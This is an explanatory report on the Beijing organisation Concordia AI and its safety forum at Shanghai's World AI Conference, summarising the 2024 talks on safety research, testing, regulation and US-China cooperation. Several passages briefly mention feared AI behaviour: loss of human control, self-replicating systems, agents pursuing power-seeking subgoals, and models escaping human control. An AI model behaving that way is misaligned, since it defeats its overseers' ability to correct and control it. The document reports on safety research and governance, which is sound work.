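# How Concordia AI came to host the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference

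## What are Concordia AI and the World AI Conference?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety and governance. It hosts a forum on these subjects at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual state-backed event in Shanghai. The earliest WAIC session in Concordia AI's published record is the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum of 5 July 2024, which it described in its newsletter. Concordia AI also reported chairing a sub-forum of the same name on 9 December 2023, at a different conference organized by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The WAIC series still runs, and the post list of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter includes takeaways from a "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum" at the 2026 conference.

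### Concordia AI

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, which generally means a business that sells services but exists for a social purpose rather than for its owners' profit. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, from late summer 2023, the organization said that it gives expert advice on AI safety and governance, supports the communities working on AI safety in China, and promotes international cooperation.

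In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published the next spring, three of its staff wrote that Concordia AI had run China's first fellowship program on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024). It had also co-written a report on the responsible open release of large models and attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out the first edition of their report there. The newsletter had a little over 700 subscribers at that point, including people in AI laboratories, governments and think tanks. Concordia AI was a small organization that provided information and introduced people to each other, so hosting forums suited it well.

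The first newsletter issue described Concordia AI as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". Zhou, Ng and Tse repeated this in a conflict-of-interest note and added that the organization had received consulting fees from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They did not name the companies but wrote that none of those dealings concerned the report. They also called Concordia AI a "certified" social enterprise, without naming the certifier.

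An organization can be independent in this sense and still have considerable contact with the state. According to the same report, Concordia AI holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. The report itself lists the organization's advisory work as a possible source of bias.

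None of these self-descriptions gives Concordia AI's founding date or names its funders. It was active by 10 June 2023, when it co-hosted a day of talks at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference. *Brian Tse*, a biography from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute with roots in Oxford, calls his organization "Concordia Consulting". That may be an earlier name, though the biography is undated, and it would fit an organization funded partly by consulting fees. The Bush China Foundation's profile, also titled *Brian Tse*, calls Concordia AI a startup.

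Tse founded the organization and still leads it. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety and governance, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore government conference on AI. He then advised the Partnership on AI, a US-based association of companies and civil-society groups. He sat on the program committees of safety workshops at several computer science conferences and co-edited a book, *Global Perspective on AI Governance*, for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. According to GovAI, he also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. He studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. By May 2024 he belonged to the consultative network of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

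Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event announcement from some time after July 2025, describes Tse as an "AI Governance Advisor" to the World AI Conference. The announcement gives no starting date for the role, so the role could have helped Concordia AI get its session or followed from the session's success.

The organization has since grown and now has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the report's three authors, oversees its international work. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico article relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Tse and Ng said the discussions touched on whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said American researchers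 wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

### The World AI Conference

WAIC began in September 2018, and Xi Jinping sent a letter of congratulation to the opening. He called AI a "development opportunity" that would also bring "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* treats the letter as a sign of central approval from the start. Governance was on the conference's agenda, at least rhetorically, six years before Concordia AI's first recorded session there.

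In practice, the early editions were mostly about industry. *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025) is the best year-by-year account, but it is a promotional feature in the state newspaper China Daily, so its figures deserve some caution. It reports that 72,000 guests came in 2018 and that the talking point of 2019 was a dialogue between Alibaba founder Jack Ma and Elon Musk. The 2020 edition was a "cloud summit" with more than 250 million online views. From 2021 the conference combined forums with exhibitions, competitions and demonstrations. Generative AI and robotics were the hot topics of 2023.

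The event changed substantially in 2024, when the organizers renamed it the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. A Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance was released at the opening ceremony. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke at the opening that year and again in 2025. Nobody of his rank had attended before 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the 2025 conference. In July 2026, President Xi gave the keynote, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, describes that ninth edition as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development.

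The number of invited experts stayed almost the same from 2025 to 2026, although the keynote speaker changed from the Premier to Xi. Yuan counted just over 1,572 guests for 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign speakers, along with official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations. The two counts may not use the same categories, but they suggest that the conference had already reached its full size as a gathering of specialists while its diplomatic importance was still growing.

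### Who hosts it

Chinese event listings distinguish the host (主办), in whose name an event is held, from the organizer (承办), which runs it. WAIC's hosts are state bodies. Eight of them hosted the 2023 conference, according to *关于2023世界人工智能大会情况介绍* ("Introduction to the 2023 World AI Conference"), a briefing that invited universities to take part. Nine hosted in 2024, according to China Daily's editorial of 5 July 2024, *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* ("To advance shared governance of AI, the world needs a 'Chinese approach'").

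| Host | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (internet regulator) | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | yes |
| China Association for Science and Technology | yes | yes |
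| Shanghai Municipal Government | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | no |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | no | yes |
| Ministry of Education | no | yes |

The Foreign Ministry's arrival fits the conference's new name. The conference's earlier backers had come from the economic, technical and scientific parts of the state. The ministry joined them in the same year that the conference added a "high-level meeting" on global governance and Concordia AI had its first recorded WAIC session. The timing suggests a connection, since a forum full of foreign safety researchers was clearly more useful to a conference with diplomatic aims than to a trade fair. The Education Ministry's arrival is harder to explain. The Academy of Engineering's absence is weaker evidence than the presence of the two new ministries, because the source is a newspaper editorial, not a formal program.

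### How the program is built

The events with the most political weight at WAIC are at the top of the program. According to Concordia AI, the 2025 opening ceremony was followed by the Main Forum (主论坛), which several ministries backed and which was in effect an extension of the ceremony. The program also had two plenary sessions (全体会议), one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety. A separate ministerial meeting that year brought together officials from China and more than thirty other countries and international organizations. In 2024, the top tier had consisted of three main forums, on global AI governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers.

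Even the plenaries have outside organizers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-supported coalition of Chinese institutions, ran the 2025 plenary on development and safety. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, ran the one on scientific frontiers with an academic alliance and the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district.

The ordinary forums rank below this tier, and there were more than a hundred of them in 2025. Yuan says governments organize a dozen or so and calls the rest "ecological" forums, a literal translation of the Chinese word for a business ecosystem. United Nations agencies such as UNESCO and the World Meteorological Organization have run their own forums, as have foreign research bodies such as the Fields Institute, a Canadian mathematics center.

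The 2023 briefing for universities shows the lower tiers in more detail through its plan for one branch venue, in the Zhangjiang technology district. That venue alone was to have one "core" forum, on the metaverse, two "theme" forums and twenty industry and company forums. The draft timetable included sessions on chips, farming, the oceans, biomedicine and investment, most of them half a day long.

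Concordia AI's forum is one of these many smaller sessions. By Concordia AI's own count, WAIC had 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A place on the program is therefore weaker evidence of official favor than the list of ministries heading the conference might suggest.

### The call for forum hosts

An outside institution could get such a place by answering an advertisement. On 28 February 2023, the organizers met at the Shanghai World Expo Exhibition Hall to review the previous year's conference and start preparing for the next, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city department responsible for industry. The organizing office reported that the 2022 conference had 121 events and more than 1,200 guests. It also claimed an online exhibition audience of 638 million, which presumably counts views rather than people.

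Donghao Lansheng, the Shanghai state-owned group that operates the conference, then issued an open call for 2023, which the English text calls an "AI Recruitment Post." The call listed forum hosting first, followed by categories including speakers, exhibits, events and demonstrations of AI applications. The company also announced a first batch of partner institutions and a partnership program meant to keep activities going all year. The Shanghai Law Society, the Hong Kong Trade Development Council and the private technology company Tencent spoke on behalf of the partners.

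The commission's account does not mention Concordia AI or include selection criteria, fees or a list of applicants. The call for outside hosts was for the July 2023 conference, a year before the first recorded Concordia AI session. It shows that the operator was publicly seeking outside hosts at the time, so a small organization without a government sponsor could plausibly have gained a place through an ordinary application.

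### Frontier AI and the two meanings of 安全

Concordia AI's usage is the best guide to two terms in the 2024 forum's name. Zhou, Ng and Tse used the Bletchley Park summit's definition of frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks. They also included narrow systems in dangerous domains, such as models for bioengineering.

They placed AI systems on two scales, generality and potential harm. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did not count as frontier AI because they were narrow and low-risk. GPT-3 was general but not capable enough to count, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were included. These examples date from May 2024 and look modest now, because the frontier moves as the most capable models improve.

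The second term is 人工智能安全, the usual Chinese for "AI safety". The word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". The authors use "AI safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse. They use "AI security" to mean protecting the systems themselves from attack, for instance by preventing theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or securing the buildings where developers train it. Some problems involve both, such as a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or one that fails when given deliberately hostile input. When a Chinese text doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, the authors translate the phrase as "AI safety/security".

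Because of this ambiguity, a session with 安全 in its title on a Chinese program may deal with the loss of human control over advanced AI, with data protection, or with keeping banned content out of a chatbot's answers. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that China's influential industry associations focused mostly on content and data security in early 2024, and much less on the risks of frontier models. The word "frontier" in the forum's name indicated that its subject was this narrower set of risks.

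## When did the forum begin, and what led to it?

The forum at WAIC most likely began with the session of 5 July 2024. Concordia AI did not call that session the first, but no record of an earlier one has been found in English or Chinese. The organization had already helped run similar events at other conferences in Beijing in June 2023 and Hong Kong that December. The Hong Kong event had the same name as the Shanghai one, so it is easy to date the start of the series seven months too early.

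### The Beijing forum of June 2023

On 10 June 2023, the Beijing Academy of AI's conference included a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment (AI安全与对齐), which Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated. The speakers came from leading Western AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind) and from universities including Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking University.

In the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI highlighted a few of the speeches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for global cooperation with China on reducing AI risks and wanted Chinese researchers to contribute to technical alignment work. Western media covered his speech widely. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), discussed how AI systems' decisions could reflect everyone's interests. They also discussed how countries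 could start cooperating before an arms race over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

Two other speakers discussed the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, explained why superintelligence might arrive earlier than he had once thought and why people would find it hard to stay in control. Huang Tiejun, the head of the Beijing academy, argued that we know too little about building safe AI to end the discussion.

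Concordia AI was already helping to bring prominent Western and Chinese researchers together a year before the Shanghai forum. But it was a co-host at a well-known institute's conference, and the institute's reputation may explain much of the guest list.

### Governance sessions at WAIC 2023

WAIC took place four weeks later, from 6 to 8 July. At a press briefing on 29 June, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) described a program with ten themed forums and two plenary sessions on technological innovation and industrial development. The forum themes included "rule of law and security", chips, robotics, the metaverse and self-driving cars. The city also promised forums on AI governance, the ethics of science and technology, and trustworthy AI.

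These sessions went ahead, and *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023), a short item from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, confirms that several forums dealt with regulation and risk. The best documented is the Intelligent Society Forum in Shanghai's Yangpu District. Tongji University's *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (2023) lists four co-organizers: two of the university's research centers, a national experimental base for "intelligent social governance" and the China (Shanghai) Digital City Research Institute.

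At the forum, Tongji released ethical guidelines and a risk assessment for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It also published a white paper with the technology company Baidu on legal responsibility for self-driving cars. UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos spoke by video about biased data, inequality and the carbon emissions of language models, as Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) reports.

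Other governance work at the conference came from institutions close to the state. On 7 July, an ethics center at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, issued a draft self-regulatory convention on generative AI. China Daily's *Ethical governance of AI urged at WAIC* (2023) also quotes a ministry official who promised support for new standards and regulations, a law professor who thought copyright-style infringement was generative AI's biggest challenge, and a construction executive who worried about leaks of confidential data. CAICT also joined Shanghai AI Lab, Wuhan University and the financial technology company Ant Group in a proposal on trustworthy AI, meant to raise awareness of data governance, privacy and ethics, according to Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions*.

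WAIC's 2023 program therefore included plenty of governance, but the reported discussions were mostly about present-day legal and commercial problems. The loss of control that Hinton and Huang had discussed in Beijing hardly appears in this coverage. Elon Musk came closest in a video speech, saying that people needed to be careful to make sure AI benefits humanity. The news reports cover only part of the conference, so a session on frontier risks could have gone unreported.

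Concordia AI does not appear in any of these accounts, and its own newsletter is better evidence that it had no session at WAIC. The first issue looked back over three months that included WAIC, and discussed events as late as 15 August, but did not mention the conference. Its section on the organization's recent work described only one event, the Beijing forum of 10 June. If Concordia AI had also held a forum in early July, it would almost certainly have publicized it too.

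This doesn't rule out a smaller role, such as a staff member speaking on another institution's panel. Neither the city's briefing nor the press reports listed every forum at the 2023 conference. The chronology would change if a complete program showed that Concordia AI hosted a session that year, but it would then be unclear why the organization left the session out of its newsletter.

### The Hong Kong sub-forum of December 2023

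Concordia AI first used the name "Frontier AI Safety and Governance" for a session at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. That conference began in 2020, and an institute at Tsinghua University organized the earlier editions with support from United Nations agencies. In 2023 it moved to Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) became a joint organizer. HKUST (2023) announced that more than 50 experts would take part over two days. Concordia AI, which was not a neutral judge because it chaired one of the sessions, called the event "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China".

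Concordia AI called its part a sub-forum, but HKUST's *Schedule* (2023), the official program, lists it as a "parallel session" chaired by Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng. It was scheduled for three hours on the afternoon of 9 December, in the same lecture theater as that morning's keynote speeches.

The first half of the session focused on what scientists and AI developers could do to support the safety and governance of frontier AI. The second focused on how national policymakers and the international community could work together to promote its benefits and reduce its risks. Each half had four talks and a panel discussion, and Tse moderated both panels.

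The session had thirteen guests. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, opened it by warning that large models had unexpected capabilities but also hallucinated and lacked robustness. He wanted new methods that would make AI systems easier to interpret. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic then explained his company's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security as models become more capable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University cautioned that frontier models might not be suitable for open release, but did not think keeping them closed would guarantee safety. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, argued for better understanding of how language models work and where they are heading.

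Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, said that governance should cover a model's whole life cycle and included existential risks among the dangers. In the panel discussion, he predicted that aligning models would eventually take more computing power than training them, and he argued for spending more on alignment for that reason. The panelists agreed that testing models was important but pointed out the limits of the available tests.

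The second half was more about politics. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank, suggested that countries agree on broad goals such as peace and prosperity before coordinating standards. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in Washington, compared the European Union's legislation with the American approach of governing by executive order. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist from Shanghai, argued that technical alignment could not replace outside oversight, including third-party audits. Wan Sie Lee, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, described her government's work on testing AI systems.

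In the closing panel, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said that tensions between countries were leading them to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi of Tsinghua agreed that political rhetoric had to move away from competition, such as export controls, and toward common interests. Concordia AI, the organizer, reported a consensus that even speculative risks from frontier AI could not be ignored. It had presumably helped to choose the guests, so its summary is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole.

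The session ended with the release of a draft report in Chinese, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety". It had four institutional co-authors:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for International AI Governance
- Tsinghua University's Foundation Model Research Center
- Shanghai AI Lab's AI Governance Research Center
- Concordia AI

The draft set out practices that developers of frontier models might adopt, along with relevant Chinese and foreign policies. Concordia AI was still collecting comments from experts and planned to publish a final version in 2024. The report shows that Concordia AI was already working with Shanghai AI Lab seven months before the Shanghai forum.

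### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

The Shanghai forum kept the Hong Kong session's name and much of its format, with talks grouped under broad themes and followed by discussions that Concordia AI's staff moderated. It was larger, with four themes instead of two and 26 speakers instead of 13. Concordia AI said it had "moderated and chaired" the Hong Kong session but "hosted" the Shanghai forum.

Zhou Bowen was the only guest to speak at both the Hong Kong session and the Shanghai forum. By July 2024, when he gave the forum's closing remarks, he was director of Shanghai AI Lab. Wan Sie Lee represented Singapore's government in Hong Kong, and Ruimin He, the country's chief AI officer, represented it in Shanghai. SCAI, the Singapore government's AI conference, also listed Tse as a contributor in a profile dated 4 December 2023, five days before the Hong Kong session.

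Three more people from the wider Hong Kong conference also spoke at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, had given a keynote in Hong Kong on security issues in next-generation AI. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, had spoken by video link about managing frontier AI risks, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua had chaired the academic committee. Concordia AI may well have known them from elsewhere, but all three had been on the same program as its session in Hong Kong.

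The organization's international standing was also growing. Tse had attended the British safety summit a month before the Hong Kong session. In May 2024, Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited to the follow-up summit in Seoul, and it later published Tse's remarks from the ministers' session. That session also covered the interim version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio presented the report's findings in Shanghai that July.

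The July 2024 forum was probably Concordia AI's first at WAIC, but the evidence is indirect. The 2023 record doesn't mention one, and Concordia AI's report on the 2024 forum doesn't refer to an earlier edition. Its review of the 2025 conference notes that WAIC had held its first plenary focused on AI safety, but mentions Concordia AI's own forum that year without numbering it. It is therefore safest to call the July 2024 forum "the earliest documented session".

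### How Concordia AI got its place at WAIC

No available source explains how Concordia AI obtained its place on the 2024 program, and the published record does not include an application, an invitation or an agreement with the organizers. Concordia AI may have applied, since WAIC's operator had advertised for forum hosts the year before.

Personal connections could have helped, since Tse had worked with Shanghai institutions for years before the forum. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute names him as one of two executive editors of "AI Governance in 2019", a collection of comments from fifty experts around the world. The Shanghai Institute for Science of Science published it, according to Shine's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI*. Tse also co-edited a book for Tongji University Press, and Tongji ran one of the governance forums at WAIC 2023.

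Shanghai AI Lab is a more likely source of help. It had taken part in WAIC in 2023 and co-written the Hong Kong draft report, and several of its senior staff spoke at the 2024 forum. This evidence is circumstantial, since its staff could have come as ordinary guests after Concordia AI had already secured its place.

A proposal for a forum on frontier AI safety also probably had a better chance in 2024 than it would have had a year earlier. A reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao wrote on 5 July 2024 that WAIC discussed governance every year, but had never given it such prominence or so many sessions. The reporter thought this was wise and repeated two figures heard at the conference, which may not be reliable. The leading AI countries had reportedly suffered ten times as many AI safety incidents in 2023 as in 2022, and less than 1% of computing power reportedly went to safety, while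 99% went to making AI perform better.

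## What was the 2024 forum for, and what was said there?

The forum on 5 July 2024 brought Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss the safety of the most capable AI systems. Concordia AI described it by its four themes (safety research, safety testing, safety guidance and international cooperation) and did not state a formal aim. It said the main discussions covered the limits of current safety methods, common international standards for testing, differences between national approaches to governance, and the need for countries to deal with AI risks together.

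Judging by the program, Concordia AI probably hoped to build enough shared understanding to make international agreement on testing possible. At the Seoul summit that May, Brian Tse had called for international red lines for AI safety testing, with agreed tests and countermeasures for the biggest risks, according to Concordia AI's transcript of his remarks. The forum covered similar topics. Scientists explained why safety was unsolved, testers discussed how to measure the risks, policy experts compared national rules, and the last group of speakers considered what countries could do together.

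Eleven of the 26 speakers came from institutions outside mainland China. WAIC's organizers wanted such guests too. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and spoke at the forum, said in an interview that the organizers were keen to present China as open and responsible about AI (Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, 2024).

### Safety research

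Yoshua Bengio presented the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The British government had commissioned the report and Bengio had led it, with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the senior advisers (Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the forum's host, was in the writing group, so Concordia had some stake in the findings.

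Bengio mainly argued that existing technical methods did not reduce the risks enough. He called for international cooperation, risk thresholds and early warning mechanisms. He also wanted investment in "safe-by-design" AI, which means building safety into a system from the start.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that safety training breaks down easily under adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. She described newer techniques that control a model by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. She too favored safe-by-design systems, with mathematical guarantees.

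In the discussion that followed, Song and three Chinese researchers agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. They had different dangers in mind:

- Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.
- Song wanted early detection of AI agents that develop dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, while pursuing the goals people give them.
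- Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behavior from inside the model when an agent acts in an open environment.
- Shao Jing, who led Shanghai AI Lab's large-model safety team, expected risks to grow in specialized fields such as scientific research.

These four were admitting that their own field's methods fell short, though safety researchers do have an interest in saying that safety needs more research. Their judgment has held up. Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading scientists did not know how to keep AI safe as it became more powerful. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

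The experts agreed less about urgency. Gao Wen spoke at the forum about risks from AGI and proposed several layers of prevention, including more interpretable models and technical standards. But Sheehan reports that at WAIC that week Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research toward safety. Gao still took the danger seriously. In 2021 he had co-written a paper arguing that an AGI able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human abilities, and that this would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures.

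### The balance between safety and capability

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed that 10% of AI research and development effort should go to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a share of one third.

The higher figure matches a proposal in a well-known paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". According to Sheehan, the October 2023 version called on major technology companies to spend one third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang was an author of the version that *Science* published on 20 May 2024, less than seven weeks before he asked for 10%. An announcement on the website of Tsinghua University's public policy school, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), confirms his authorship.

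Concordia AI's summary gives no reasons for either number. Zhang may have thought developers might accept a 10% target. Even 10% would have been a large increase if the figure heard at WAIC that week, less than 1% of computing power, was roughly right.

Zhang's other proposals were tiered governance, ways of identifying AI-generated content, clear red lines and better international communication. He had already made five governance recommendations in an essay dated 6 June, *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some views on the development of AI"), so he may have been repeating a prepared program.

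Zhou Bowen focused on rates of progress instead of budgets. In his closing remarks he set out the "45-degree law", which he had presented to a WAIC plenary the day before. Xinmin Evening News (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, described the graph he showed there, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Along a 45-degree line, every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Wang Yingchun, also of Shanghai AI Lab, told the forum that the ratio should be about 1:1.

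Zhou argued that AI was far below this line. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was fragmented and mostly happened after developers had built a model. He blamed lower investment in safety, which had less systematic research, fewer talented people, weaker commercial incentives and less computing power than capability work. He accepted short-term departures from the line but thought that AI should not stay on either side of it for long. Staying above it, he said, would hold back development and industrial use.

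That December, his colleagues turned the idea into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou and Wang co-authored. The paper puts catastrophic "red lines" in the part of the graph where capability is far ahead of safety. An earlier "yellow line" would serve as a warning. Models below it would need only basic testing, and models beyond it would face stricter checks.

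The paper also describes three layers of technical work, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning:

1. Approximate alignment trains a model on data that reflects human values.
2. Intervention lets people or other models examine and correct a model's reasoning and behavior, for example through feedback or by changing its internal features.
3. Reflection has the model evaluate its own decisions and consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

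Zhou told the plenary that current technology was mostly at the first stage, with some attempts at the second. At the forum he called for AI systems capable of reflection and counterfactual reasoning, which belong to the third stage.

The law is weak as a rule for developers because Yang and colleagues give no common unit for capability and safety. Without one, nobody can measure the angle, since rescaling either axis changes it. The paper also leaves empirical validation to future work. For now, "45 degrees" is best read as a statement of priorities. It doesn't settle the argument between 10% and one third, because equal progress need not require equal spending.

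### Safety testing

Warning lines are useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed them. Wei Kai, who directs the AI research institute at the state-backed think tank CAICT, said AI capabilities were changing so quickly that there were gaps in the understanding of how models perform. He presented CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, which he said helped assess red lines in AI development and use and also addressed social ethics.

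CAICT had launched the benchmark that April with China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. It covered ethics, data security and content security, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025). Some questions came closer to frontier risks by testing whether a model showed hostility to humanity or would help with hazardous chemicals, but most of the alliance's benchmarking dealt with ordinary content security. The speakers agreed that AI needed safety testing, but Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks could measure quite different things.

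Chris Meserole had practical advice on making tests more informative. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. He recommended that testers:

- allow for the way small changes in a prompt can change the answer
- think carefully about how much of an evaluation to publish
- test whole systems as well as the models inside them
- cover both normal use and deliberate attacks
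- measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what someone could already do with, say, a web search

The last point matters for the biggest risks. A model that repeats dangerous information from a public website adds much less risk than one that helps a beginner use that information.

Wei also argued for third-party testers, which he said act as a bridge and provide a public good by letting companies spend less on safety. CAICT is itself a tester, so he was partly arguing for his own institution. Ruimin He of Singapore said his country had helped industry by sharing AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit.

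None of the panelists seems to have thought the available tests were good enough. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab said that understanding of large-model risks was still limited and called for more rigorous methods. His laboratory was helping to write a Chinese standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI. He and Meserole both wanted international cooperation, and Meserole suggested starting with a "shared vocabulary", so that people in different countries would mean the same thing by terms such as "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

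In December 2024, Concordia AI held a closed-door workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation. According to Concordia AI, more than 20 specialists from over six countries discussed an international consensus on safety testing. The workshop continued the forum's testing theme, although Concordia AI did not describe it as a result of the forum.

### Safety guidance

The sharpest difference over national rules concerned risk-based regulation, which applies stricter rules to more dangerous AI systems. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, pointed out the limits of this approach and said that China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy. She said this meant separating immediate risks from uncertain future effects and considering both short-term and long-term needs, including safe development, services and infrastructure.

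Her argument is easiest to understand by comparison with the European Union's AI Act. Sheehan explained to Colville that the EU wrote one broad law for most AI systems and sorted them into tiers of risk. China issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, each aimed at a problem regulators had already identified. Chinese policymakers worried that a long legislative process would produce a law that was already out of date when it passed. ChatGPT appeared late in the drafting of the EU law and forced a significant rethink. It also disrupted China's deepfake rules, which had come out only five days earlier, but regulators had a new regulation ready within months.

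Other speakers had good reasons to keep risk at the center. Zhang Ya-Qin's tiered governance and Bengio's risk thresholds both depend on judging how dangerous a system is. This approach lets regulators concentrate on the worst dangers without burdening everything else. It can also cover a new danger before it causes a problem, which is harder with rules written for one application at a time. Zhang Linghan's alternative is vaguer. She linked it to the "community of shared future for humankind", a slogan of Chinese diplomacy, and it's hard to see how an inspector would test for that.

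She also spoke openly about China's economic interests, calling the country a "leading follower" whose rules had to encourage AI development while providing a reasonable framework of legal responsibility. She hoped a national AI law would be a "calling card" for the Chinese model abroad. That same month, an official in China's legislature indicated that AI legislation would be incremental, according to Concordia AI.

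The foreign speakers had different views of what safety meant. Gaël Varoquaux, of the French research institute Inria, listed misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of power in the AI industry as the harms France was trying to prevent. He did not include loss of control. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a Berkeley center for human-compatible AI, argued that people are wrong to treat regulation as opposed to innovation, and safety as opposed to capability. He also objected to people confusing red lines with a pause in AI development. A red line forbids particular dangers and can allow other work to continue.

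### International cooperation

Sheehan argued that the United States and China should put "safety in parallel" ahead of "safety by agreement". He said that national leaders might find it hard to reach an agreement soon, but that technical and policy experts from the two countries could start exchanging good practice immediately, and that their work might prepare the way for a high-level deal.

He developed the idea two years later. Under "safety in parallel", as Sheehan describes it, each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Contact between the two countries lets experts share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. It also lets each government learn what the other is doing, which makes it less likely to assume that its rival has abandoned safety to win a race.

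Sharing tests is risky because learning to detect an ability can be close to learning how to build it. Sheehan proposes sharing methods that help safety much more than capability. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. He does not think the talks require trust, since experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has worked seriously on a problem. He opposes trading safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports. He concedes that the whole approach may not be enough.

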